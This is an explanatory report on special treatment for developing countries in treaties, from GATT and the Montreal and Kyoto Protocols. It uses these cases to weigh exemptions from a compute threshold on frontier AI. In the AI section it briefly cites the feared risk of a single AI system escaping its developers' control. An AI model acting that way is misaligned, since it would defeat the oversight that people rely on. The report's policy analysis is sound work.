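# Special treatment for developing countries in AI governance, and whether it weakens collective limits

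## What special treatment for developing countries is and why treaties use it

Special treatment, formally called special and differential treatment, consists of treaty provisions that give developing countries lighter duties, more time, or access and support that other parties do not get. Governments agree to it because a limit on a dangerous or polluting activity usually needs nearly every state to take part, and many poorer states will join only on easier terms. Trade agreements and treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and the sea contain such provisions. Negotiators discussing limits on artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide whether to offer them. But an exemption that weakens a pollution treaty only slightly may weaken an AI treaty a great deal, because the harm arises in a different way.

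In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why it is so hard to get countries to join treaties. A global public good, such as an intact ozone layer, benefits every country, including those that contributed nothing to it. Each government therefore does better individually by letting others contribute, which economists call free riding. A state can tax or fine people who try this, but nobody has that power over states. A treaty therefore binds only the governments that choose to join, and Barrett regards getting them to join as the greatest challenge treaties face.

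### From tariff rules to environmental law

Modern special treatment grew out of trade law. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a state that cut a tariff for one party had to cut it for all, and governments bargained concession for concession. Poorer countries had little to offer, and their trade grew more slowly than that of industrial countries. According to the WTO's *Part IV Trade and Development*, the parties commissioned an expert study of the problem in 1957 and later negotiated a new Part IV of the agreement, concluded on 8 February 1965 and in force from 27 June 1966. In its best-known sentence, reproduced in the WTO's *Article XXXVI Principles and Objectives*, the developed parties state that they "do not expect reciprocity" for tariff cuts that help less-developed ones. According to an accompanying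 note, this means that poorer states should not have to make contributions that conflict with their development, financial and trade needs.

The text did not define which countries counted as less-developed. Some members of the drafting committee thought a definition was neither necessary nor feasible at that stage, while others wanted a systematic way to identify them. The text's legal force was also uncertain. When Brazil complained about subsidised European sugar exports, the European Communities replied that Article XXXVI contained only principles and objectives, which no specific measure could infringe. The panel concluded in 1980 that the Communities had failed to work with other parties towards those principles.

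Part IV did not meet one of the poorer states' demands, that rich countries charge lower tariffs on their goods than on everyone else's. GATT's rule of equal treatment forbade such preferences. The parties allowed them by a temporary waiver in 1971, as the United Nations recounts, and then gave them a lasting basis in GATT's *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979), which trade lawyers call the Enabling Clause. According to *Balancing Rights and Obligations in the WTO*, this decision brought the phrase "special and differential treatment" into trade vocabulary, although the idea was older. In paragraph 7, the less-developed parties recorded their expectation that they would take on more obligations as their economies grew. Lawyers call this graduation, meaning that a state loses special treatment once it passes a stated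 level of development or capability. The Enabling Clause sets no level, date or test for it.

Environmental law adopted the idea for a different reason. Philippe Cullet's *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law* traces it to decolonisation, which brought many new and much poorer states into the international system. Rich countries wanted action on problems that were not yet urgent for the new states, which in turn wanted the equity they had mostly failed to win in economic law. The compromise appears in Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) as "common but differentiated responsibilities": all states share a duty to protect the environment, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the damage and its means to repair it. The United States stated at the time that it did not read Principle 7 as creating any obligation or liability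 for developed countries. Under Principle 11, standards that suit some countries may impose unwarranted costs on developing ones, while under Principle 14, states should discourage the relocation of seriously harmful activities to other states. These principles can conflict when a factory moves to a developing country to escape a strict standard.

Special treatment had wider consequences once it spread from trade treaties to environmental ones. The cost of a poor country's high tariff falls mainly on its own consumers and on foreign exporters, whereas every country bears some of the damage if a poor country keeps emitting a pollutant that others have banned.

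### Five instruments and three tests of eligibility

Treaty drafters have five main instruments for treating states differently. An exemption releases a class of states from a duty that binds other parties. For example, the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires coastal states to grant certain fishing rights to landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states, with a small exemption for coastal states that depend overwhelmingly on their own fisheries. A grace period delays a duty for a class of states by a fixed time, as in Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

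With a lower level of duty, every state has an obligation from the start, but some have to do less. The legal scholar Christopher Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, cites a European directive on large boilers and furnaces. It required Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 70% from 1980 levels by 2003, but allowed Greece to raise its emissions by 6%, Ireland by 25% and Portugal by 79%. Unequal duties do not always favour poorer states. The naval treaty of 1922, which Stone also cites, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan only 315,000.

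The remaining instruments add benefits without changing the duty. An access provision is a promise that parties will receive technology, materials, services or training. Funding covers some or all of the cost of compliance. Drafters can also make the duty depend on the benefit. Under Article 4(7) of the 1992 climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether they receive money and technology from developed countries.

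Treaties often combine these instruments. Drafters can also produce a similar effect without naming any group of countries, by asking each state to act "as far as possible and as appropriate", wording that Stone finds in the biodiversity convention. The WTO's classification of special treatment, which the University of Adelaide reproduces, has six categories, including transitional periods, flexibility of commitments and technical assistance.

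All of these instruments except the catch-all formula need a rule for who qualifies. Under self-declaration, each state decides whether it counts as developing. The WTO uses this method, which has caused long disputes there. A fixed list names the countries that qualify. The United Nations keeps such a list for the least developed countries, the group of poorest states, with published criteria for joining and leaving. As of November 2025, the list had 44 countries, 37 of them WTO members, according to the United Nations' *Special treatment regarding obligations and flexibilities under WTO rules*. A list without such criteria becomes outdated or is odd from the start. Stone points out that under the Kyoto climate treaty, Greece and Portugal had emissions targets while Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had none.

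Drafters can instead use a measured indicator that tracks the activity the treaty is meant to limit, such as consumption of the restricted substance per person. At least on paper, a state that grows past the line then loses its status without a diplomatic quarrel. Cullet, who defends special treatment, would also choose beneficiaries by environmental and social indicators rather than by a simple division between North and South. Mbakiso Magwape, a tax and trade lawyer writing for ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, similarly argues from the WTO's experience that fair eligibility criteria matter for the current negotiations on a United Nations tax convention, but are hard to agree on when developing countries differ so much.

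### The case for special treatment

The oldest argument for special treatment is fairness, and it takes two forms. The first is that states that grew rich by causing a problem should do more to repair it. Cullet thinks this fits climate change especially well, since past emissions correlate with present wealth, but he notes that developed countries have never accepted a historical reading of the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The second is that identical duties place unequal burdens on states that are now very unequal, and that a legal order that ignores this loses its legitimacy with most of the world's countries.

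Stone doubted that treaties are the right place to correct such inequality. Cullet quotes him accepting, for the sake of argument, that the rich should transfer wealth to the poor, but asking why they should do so by granting a "right to pollute" instead of increasing aid. Cullet answers that the rules themselves must be acceptable to those who live under them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks formal equality is enough, but it is a weaker argument for choosing exemptions over money. Stone's question still applies wherever the exempted activity is itself dangerous.

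A more practical argument is that some governments lack the capacity to carry out a duty even if they accept it. Farhana Yamin, who followed the climate negotiations closely, told Stone that many poorer countries lacked the institutions to monitor their own emissions. Heather Baser, in another chapter of the task force's volume, found that most developing countries could neither take a full part in negotiations on global public goods nor implement the results. Lack of capacity is a reason for training, funding and perhaps a delay while a government builds the institutions it needs, but it is a weak reason for a permanent exemption, because capacity can grow.

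The most important argument for special treatment in a global limit is that it persuades more states to join, and this argument doesn't depend on any view of justice. Where countries differ greatly, a treaty can benefit the world as a whole but leave some countries worse off, and those countries will stay out unless somebody compensates them. Barrett calls this compensation a side payment and credits the ozone treaty's success partly to combining such payments with trade restrictions on states that stayed outside. Cullet, writing from a legal perspective, regards special treatment as a precondition for strong environmental results, since poorer states would not otherwise join.

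### The case against it

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity from states bound by a limit to states that are not. Barrett describes leakage through trade. When a country restricts pollution, its industry's costs rise, production becomes relatively cheaper elsewhere, and other countries produce and pollute more. This happens even if no firm sets out to evade the treaty. Leakage also penalises the states that acted, which makes them less willing to act again.

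Critics also argue that special treatment tends to continue after the reasons for it have gone. Stevens, in *Special and Differential Treatment*, recalls that many observers of the trade round that created the WTO expected such provisions to be temporary. Instead, developing countries became dissatisfied with the WTO and interest in the provisions revived. That counts against the provisions only if the underlying inequality has gone, and Cullet insists that it has not. Stone reports a further worry among developed countries that economies that develop under lax rules will find those rules hard to give up in fifteen or twenty years. He also cites Michael Hart and Bill Dymond, who argued in 2003 that special treatment in trade was more likely to slow development than to help it.

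The free-riding objection is the one politicians have used most bluntly. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told senators that he opposed the Kyoto treaty "because it exempts 80 per cent of the world", including China and India. *Why Cooperate?* (Jonathan Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, summarises Barrett's economic version of the objection. Exempt states had a reason to let others do the work, and the states with duties had no assurance that their own efforts would solve the problem. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete. Replacing fossil fuels was also far more expensive than replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and the cost would have burdened poor people more. Exemptions may therefore be blamed for difficulties that a treaty would have had without them.

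### When the sum matters and when one actor is enough

How much weight these objections deserve depends on the kind of harm, and the most useful distinction is Barrett's between aggregate-effort and weakest-link problems. In an aggregate-effort problem, which Barrett calls "summation", the outcome depends on the sum of what all states do, so a small exempt share does little harm. He puts greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting chemicals in this class because it makes no difference where a ton of emissions is cut. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the least restrained state, so one exempt state can defeat the limit. His clearest case is disease eradication, since a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Anomaly similarly contrasts Monaco's emissions, which barely affect the climate, with polio, which still exists if even one country has it.

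To see how much an exemption weakens a treaty in each case, suppose the world carries out 100 units of a harmful activity each year, exempt states account for 10 of them, and the treaty ends the other 90.

If harm depends on total activity, banning 90 of 100 units and exempting the other 10 cuts harm by 90%, a tenth less than a universal ban would. If 30 of the banned units then move to exempt states, a problem known as leakage, 40 units remain and harm falls by only 60%. Growth also matters, because exempt activity that doubles every ten years goes from 10 units to 80 in thirty years. An open-ended exemption can therefore allow much more harm than a grace period with an end date. But if the exempt states would have refused to join a stricter treaty, their 10 units would have continued anyway. In that case the exemption itself adds no harm, and membership may at least bring reporting duties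 or a later deadline.

If one unrestrained actor is enough to cause the harm, the 10 remaining units leave the world about where 100 did. The other states have given up the activity and got almost nothing in return. Many real dangers lie between these extremes, and a simple calculation shows where. Let each unit have the same independent chance of causing a disaster in a given year:

| Chance that one unit causes the disaster | Risk with all 100 units | Risk with only the exempt 10 |
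|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 99.9% |

The treaty removes most of the risk in the top row, where the exemption looks tolerable, but almost none in the bottom row. Two people who agree on the number of exempt states and the size of their share can still disagree completely about the exemption because they disagree about how dangerous a single unit is.

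Weakest-link problems make exemptions for developing countries more harmful, but they also make help more valuable. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox. Exempting them would have made no sense, because eradication would have failed if any of them had kept the disease. Rich states had a selfish reason to pay for elimination in those countries. By Barrett's figures, the international programme cost about $100 million on top of ordinary disease control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

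### Why a limit on frontier AI looks like a weakest-link problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build such a system by training it, a process in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers as they process large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second completes about 8.6 × 10^21 in 100 days, so ten thousand such chips complete about 8.6 × 10^25. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, whatever country the developer is in. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the ten-thousand-chip training run, but not one a tenth as large. Compute is only a proxy for danger, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.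 However, a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Advocates of a limit on frontier AI treat it as close to a weakest-link problem because a single system could cause the harm they fear most, for example by escaping its developers' control or helping somebody build a weapon. Such harm would not be confined to the country where the system was trained. People can also copy and move a finished model easily, which they can't do with a chemical plant. These advocates place a sufficiently powerful training run in the lower rows of the table. Somebody who thinks a single run carries a very small risk would place it at the top and would have much less reason to object to a few exemptions.

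Even on the advocates' view, "close to" is the right phrase. A country without large numbers of advanced chips cannot carry out a frontier training run, so releasing it from the duty changes nothing at first. The danger is leakage, because a company could build its data centre in the exempt country. Some harms from AI do add up across countries. Its carbon emissions, like any others, are an aggregate-effort problem, and *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) proposes reviving common but differentiated responsibilities for them.

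Free riding and weak enforcement also hinder cooperation on AI safety, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even a company that wants to follow safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement. Offering access to technology is one way to encourage states to accept such enforcement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a joint international safety project could attract more members by licensing its commercially valuable inventions to member states at affordable prices. Draft AI treaties differ in what they offer states without frontier developers. An access provision of this kind would not permit any country to exceed a compute threshold, though the shared technology could bring a recipient closer to being able to do so.

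## The Montreal Protocol: a ten-year delay, a fund and trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut CFCs, and later agreements extended it to other chemicals. Ozone loss is an aggregate-effort problem, meaning that it depends on total emissions, so a delay for countries that used very little seemed likely to do little harm. Negotiators eventually combined that delay, set out in Article 5, with a fund for poorer members and a ban on trade with states that stayed outside the treaty.

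### Who could delay, and from what level

Under the original text, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for the delay if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person per year, either when the treaty took effect for it or at some point in the following ten years. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by its power to destroy ozone.

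A party that qualified could delay each control measure by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay it still had to keep its use below 0.3 kg per person a year, but this was a loose limit for a populous country. A country of one billion people could have used nearly 300,000 tonnes a year. For comparison, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) puts global emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, at about 350,000 tonnes a year at their peak in the late 1980s.

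When the delay ended, each party had to cut from a baseline. Developed countries used their 1986 level, and since that year was already over when governments signed, nobody could raise it. Article 5 parties used their average for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kg per person if that was lower. Their governments therefore knew years in advance that higher consumption in the mid-1990s would bring a higher allowance afterwards. Giri (2013), in *The Montreal Protocol*, sets out the two timetables for CFCs:

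| | Developed parties | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–1997 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Intermediate cuts | 75% by January 1994 | 50% by January 2005, 85% by January 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | January 1996 | 2010 |

Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes in 1987 and its consumption grew by 8% a year. Its baseline, the average for 1995 to 1997, would be about 20,000 tonnes, and the 1999 freeze would cap its consumption at that level. The first cut, in 2005, would only return it to its 1987 level. The baseline rule also rewarded countries for using more. If a country used one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years, its total allowance from mid-1999 until the phase-out rose by about seven tonnes.

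The table also shows a fourteen-year gap between the two phase-outs, although the delay was supposed to last ten. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. Developed countries later brought their own date forward to 1996. But in the current text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the ten years still run from the London timetable, so the date for developing countries stayed at 2010.

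The consumption test could in principle have ended a country's Article 5 status, but the current text applies it only up to 1 January 1999. Article 5 also sets no income level at which a party loses that status. China and several rich Gulf states still have it, so an AI limit that used Article 5 status to decide who was exempt would exempt China.

The parties reused much the same design for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a first generation of substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. Article 5 parties had to freeze their consumption in 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010. Since 2025 they have had to stay below 32.5% of that level, and they must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. These intermediate cuts force industry to start converting long before the final date and show other parties early if a country is falling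 behind.

### The Multilateral Fund and incremental cost

In 1987 the parties promised developing countries only that they would "facilitate access" to safe substitutes and facilitate aid, credits and subsidies for adopting them. They created no institution and committed no money to carry out either promise. At the London meeting in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which began work the following year.

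The fund pays the incremental cost of compliance, which is the extra cost a country bears by giving up a controlled substance. For a factory, this is the difference between its costs if it switches to a substitute and its costs if it doesn't. For example, a refrigerator maker might need $1 million of new equipment and training to stop using CFC-11, but would have spent $300,000 replacing worn-out machines anyway. Its incremental capital cost is $700,000. If the new chemical costs $150,000 more a year and the new machines save $50,000 a year in energy, the incremental operating cost is $100,000 a year. With two years of operating costs included, the factory could claim $900,000.

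Incremental cost is difficult to calculate because nobody can observe what the factory would have spent if it had kept using CFC-11. The manufacturer knows better than the fund what it had planned to spend, and has a reason to understate it. Governments therefore made "agreed" incremental costs the standard, so each project's figure is negotiated as well as calculated.

Every three years, a technical panel estimates what developing countries will need, and the parties set the fund's budget. According to the Multilateral Fund's published figures, the budget was $160 million for the first three years and $510 million for the next three. It then stayed between $450 million and $573 million per period until 2023, before rising to $965 million for 2024–2026. The budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, or about $170 million a year. That total may count some money twice, since unspent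 funds can carry over from one period to the next.

The latest round was much smaller. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over. The technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The package covers 57% of the panel's lower estimate and 41% of the higher one, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

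A shortfall in funding or technology transfer has legal consequences. Under paragraph 5 of Article 5, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" effective finance and technology transfer. Under paragraph 6, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps may notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet an obligation because the money or technology was inadequate. The parties must then consider what to do at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody may start the non-compliance procedure against that country. Donors that pay too little therefore weaken their own ability to enforce the limit. Sending a notice does not release the country from its obligation, however, because the meeting of the parties decides what happens next.

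### The trade ban, and how China and India came to join

Article 4 restricts trade with states that refuse to join. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original controlled substances from non-parties, and they later banned exports to them. The restrictions also covered products containing these substances, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties had to consider whether to include goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them.

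Under these rules, a country that stays outside the protocol loses suppliers and customers among the parties, and it loses more each time another country joins. It also gains less from attracting polluting factories, because they cannot sell their CFCs or CFC-filled products to the countries that have banned them. The trade bans therefore directly discourage leakage, which a delay or a fund cannot do by itself.

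Article 4(8) lets parties accept imports from a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds it in full compliance and it has submitted data to prove this (reprinted in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). A government could therefore avoid the ban without joining, but only by observing the treaty's limits. This makes it harder to describe the ban as mere punishment for not signing.

China and India did not join in 1987. They had about two billion people between them, so even at the ceiling of 0.3 kg per person they could have consumed 600,000 tonnes a year. Neither was near that level, but both expected many more households to buy refrigerators, and both objected to buying substitutes from the same chemical industries that had profited from CFCs. A ten-year delay would only have postponed that expense.

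China became a party in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had been created. The changes to the text between 1987 and 1990 closely match what they had asked for. A dedicated fund replaced a general undertaking to facilitate aid, and a new clause tied developing countries' compliance to effective finance. This is good evidence that the money mattered to their decision, but the import ban had also come into force by then, which raised the cost to both governments of staying outside.

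### What the delay cost

While developed countries were closing their CFC plants, production in Article 5 countries was still growing. Their reported CFC-11 production peaked in the late 1990s at a little under 50,000 tonnes a year, around a seventh of annual global CFC-11 emissions at their peak about a decade earlier. The comparison is rough because CFC-11 leaks out of foam and old equipment over many years after it is produced.

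Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions fell steadily over the fifteen years before 2002, when they levelled off at about 54,000 tonnes a year. The growth that Article 5 allowed slowed this decline but did not reverse it. This is the expected result in an aggregate-effort problem where the states with early deadlines account for most of the activity. How much of that growth was due to the delay depends on what China, India and others would have done without it. If they had stayed outside the Protocol, they could have produced as much or more, with no phase-out date in 2010.

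The delay also created two prices for CFCs. By the mid-1990s, millions of cars in the United States and Europe still had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, but new supplies had become scarce and expensive. Factories in Article 5 countries could still produce them legally, and some plants in developed countries could make limited amounts for developing countries' basic needs. Smugglers profited from the price difference, often by labelling new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade. Russia was another important source, but it had no ten-year delay and had missed its deadline, so special treatment accounts for only part of the smuggling.

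The parties responded in 1997 by requiring licences for imports and exports (Article 4B in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 2019). These licences let officials compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports and look for gaps. Illegal trade continues, but a proposal to strengthen licensing, reporting and measures against smuggling failed to win agreement in November 2026. A year earlier, delegates had postponed a decision on strengthening the protocol's institutions, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

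### CFC-11 after the deadline

The most serious known breach began after 2010, when the treaty no longer allowed any party to produce CFCs for ordinary uses. With production ended, any CFC-11 still reaching the air should have come from "banks", the gas in existing foam and equipment. As the banks emptied, emissions should have fallen and the atmospheric concentration should have declined faster each year.

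Montzka and colleagues, using mainly measurements from remote sites by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), found instead that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed. Its concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which suggests new emissions in the north, since the gas takes time to mix across the equator. After 2012, air samples rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to be rich in other industrial gases, and winds had carried this air from eastern Asia.

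The team used these data and a simple model of the atmosphere to calculate that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed simulations confirmed the rise but showed that unusual air circulation could account for up to half of the estimated increase. Faster leakage from old foam was an unlikely explanation, because the banks would have had to release gas at twice the earlier rate. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

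Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues looked for the source in 2019. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations downwind of China, and modelled air movement to trace the gas. According to Nature Asia's summary of their results, emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounts for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The origin of the rest is still unknown, partly because large regions have no station close enough to detect it.

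Emissions also understate such a breach, because foam makers were the most likely buyers and foam traps most of the gas for years. Unreported production between 2013 and 2018 may have averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, which could match or exceed the peak of legal production in developing countries in the late 1990s. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much gas escapes during foam production.

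The breach then shrank quickly. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before 2013, and emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. China had by then begun inspections and announced stricter enforcement. The timing suggests that enforcement caused the drop, but inspectors found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, so it is unclear how much any particular action achieved. The foam that factories made in those years will continue to leak.

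Because the grace period had already ended, the episode is weak evidence about the effect of a delay. Neither set of measurements shows whether ten extra years of legal production left behind skills and customers that made it easier to return to CFC-11. The measurements are more relevant to monitoring, because governments' own reports had put production close to zero since 2006 and gave no sign of a problem. Scientists detected the increase because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and they were already measuring it for research. Even so, the finding was published about five years after the increase began.

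The parties have not yet closed the gaps in this monitoring. In July 2026 the fund's Executive Committee decided to pilot projects to improve it, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). But at the November meeting, governments could not agree on terms for countries that might host new monitoring stations. They also discussed a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas whose destruction once earned factories carbon credits under the Kyoto climate treaty. They asked for further scientific analysis and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily.

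### The Kigali Amendment: two dates for developing countries

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too. This time they divided the developing countries into two groups. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) contains the starting terms for most developed countries, and paragraph 8 qua of Article 5 contains the later schedules for the two developing-country groups.

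| | Most developed parties | Most Article 5 parties | Later Article 5 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 2019 | 2024 (freeze) | 2028 (freeze) |
| First cut below baseline | 2019 | 2029, to 90% | 2032, to 90% |
| Final level | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

All parties add part of their HCFC baseline to their HFC baseline, because users who give up HCFCs often switch to HFCs at first. As with CFCs, the baseline years for developing countries were still in the future when governments signed, so a country could raise its allowance by using more HFCs in those years.

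The later group consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Over the nineteen years from 2028 to 2046, its members may consume the equivalent of 16 years at their baseline level, a quarter more than the earlier group's 12.8. Their overall advantage is larger because they have no limit before 2028.

India asked for later dates mainly because it expected rapid growth. Few Indian households had air conditioning in 2016, and a baseline from the early 2020s would have fixed the country's allowance before most could buy it. The Gulf states argued that the available substitutes might not cool buildings reliably in extreme heat. Heat, expected growth and bargaining power explain who got the most time better than poverty does, since many African countries accepted the earlier schedule despite being much poorer than Qatar or Kuwait.

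The Gulf states received both a later date and an exemption for equipment in high ambient temperatures, which paragraph 8 qua provides on criteria that the parties set. The exemption is the more precise remedy for their problem. It covers only the uses that lack a good substitute, whereas a later date for a whole country also covers uses that could have changed sooner.

### How far the protocol succeeded, and why

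Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around the middle of this century if emissions stay down. allAfrica reports a projection that full implementation of the Kigali Amendment could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, but most developing countries do not have to make their first cut under the amendment until 2029.

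Of the three measures, Barrett credits the payments and the trade restrictions, while Cullet gives more weight to special treatment as a whole. It also helped that CFCs were cheap to replace, because a few hundred million dollars every three years could pay for much of the change. Anomaly contrasts this low cost with the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

The order of events gives some support to Barrett. The 1987 treaty offered a ten-year delay and threatened a trade ban, but China and India still stayed out. They joined after the fund was created and the first import ban took effect. This sequence alone can't separate the effect of the fund from that of the ban, but it suggests that the delay was not enough to persuade countries to join, at least the two largest developing ones. The delay was also the only one of the three measures that allowed more CFCs into the atmosphere while it lasted.

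## The Kyoto Protocol: an exemption without an end date

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding limits on greenhouse gases and exempted developing countries from all of them. The ozone treaty had given these countries a ten-year delay, but Kyoto set no date for their limits to begin. The ozone delay mattered little because these countries' share of the harmful chemicals was small, whereas countries without Kyoto targets produced about a third of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990 and more than half by 2011.

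### Two groups of countries and no rule for graduation

The division between the groups dates from the 1992 climate convention. Its Annex I lists Russia, much of eastern Europe, and the mostly rich states that then belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All other parties counted as developing countries. In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate limits for the Annex I states and to ask for no new commitments from the others.

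At Kyoto, the Annex I states agreed to cut their combined emissions to 5.2% below the 1990 level, with compliance measured over 2008–2012 (Felbermayr, 2018). Their individual targets differed. European Union members later divided a joint target among themselves, which required Germany and Denmark to cut emissions by 21% but allowed Spain to increase them by 15%. Governments therefore already had a way to let a growing economy emit more without exempting it from limits.

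A country did not change groups automatically as it grew richer. The parties could amend Annex I only with the consent of the country concerned, so graduation was voluntary. Kazakhstan volunteered, and the UNFCCC secretariat has counted it as an Annex I party for Kyoto's purposes since 2009. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s but took on no target. By 2009 the list matched income poorly. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) notes that Romania had a binding cap although it ranked 99th in the world by income per person, while South Korea and Israel had none.

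### The Senate's condition

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate adopted a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The vote was 95 to 0, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997), a free-market advocacy group. In *S. Res. 98* (U.S. Senate, 1997), senators called the exemption "environmentally flawed" and opposed any treaty that bound Annex I countries unless developing countries also accepted scheduled commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions "within the same compliance period". They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of OECD countries as early as 2015.

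The ozone treaty's ten-year delay would have failed the Senate's test, which required developed and developing countries to have commitments in the same period. But a commitment to limit emissions would have been enough, and a limit can allow emissions to grow, as Spain's did. The State Department proposed waiting until after Kyoto to discuss limits for developing countries. Those countries opposed new commitments, arguing that they emitted far less per person and needed more energy to escape poverty.

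At Kyoto the American delegation, which included several senators, accepted a target of 7% below 1990 levels, according to the Congressional Record (1998). President Clinton signed the treaty but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* says the United States did not ratify the treaty because it breached the Senate's terms. This explanation is incomplete, because the resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. A Senate worried about energy costs might also have rejected a treaty without the exemption. Still, the exemption gave opponents an argument that every voting senator was willing to endorse.

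The American refusal almost prevented the treaty from taking effect. The treaty needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the others could reach that share only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in 2004, and the treaty entered into force in February 2005.

### Emissions in the two groups

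Most countries with targets met them. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that, of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than they had promised. They exceeded their limits only slightly and complied by using the treaty's trading provisions. Some of the success required no climate policy, because emissions in the former communist countries had collapsed with their heavy industry after 1990.

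Global emissions still rose. Industrial countries that had negotiated Kyoto targets, including the United States, produced 68% of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990 and 41% in 2011, according to C2ES's *Trends in carbon emissions show need for a more balanced climate agreement* (2012). The International Energy Agency's *CO2 Emissions from Fuel Combustion* (2015) shows that emissions outside Annex I almost tripled between 1990 and 2013, while Annex I emissions fell slightly. The senators' forecast for 2015 was therefore too cautious.

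If world emissions in 1990 are set at 100 units, industrial countries produced 68 and all other countries 32. By about 2011 the total was roughly 145. Industrial countries produced 41% of that, or about 59 units, nine fewer than in 1990. Other countries' emissions had risen by about 54 units, to about 86, and the world would have emitted that much even if industrial countries had cut their own emissions to zero.

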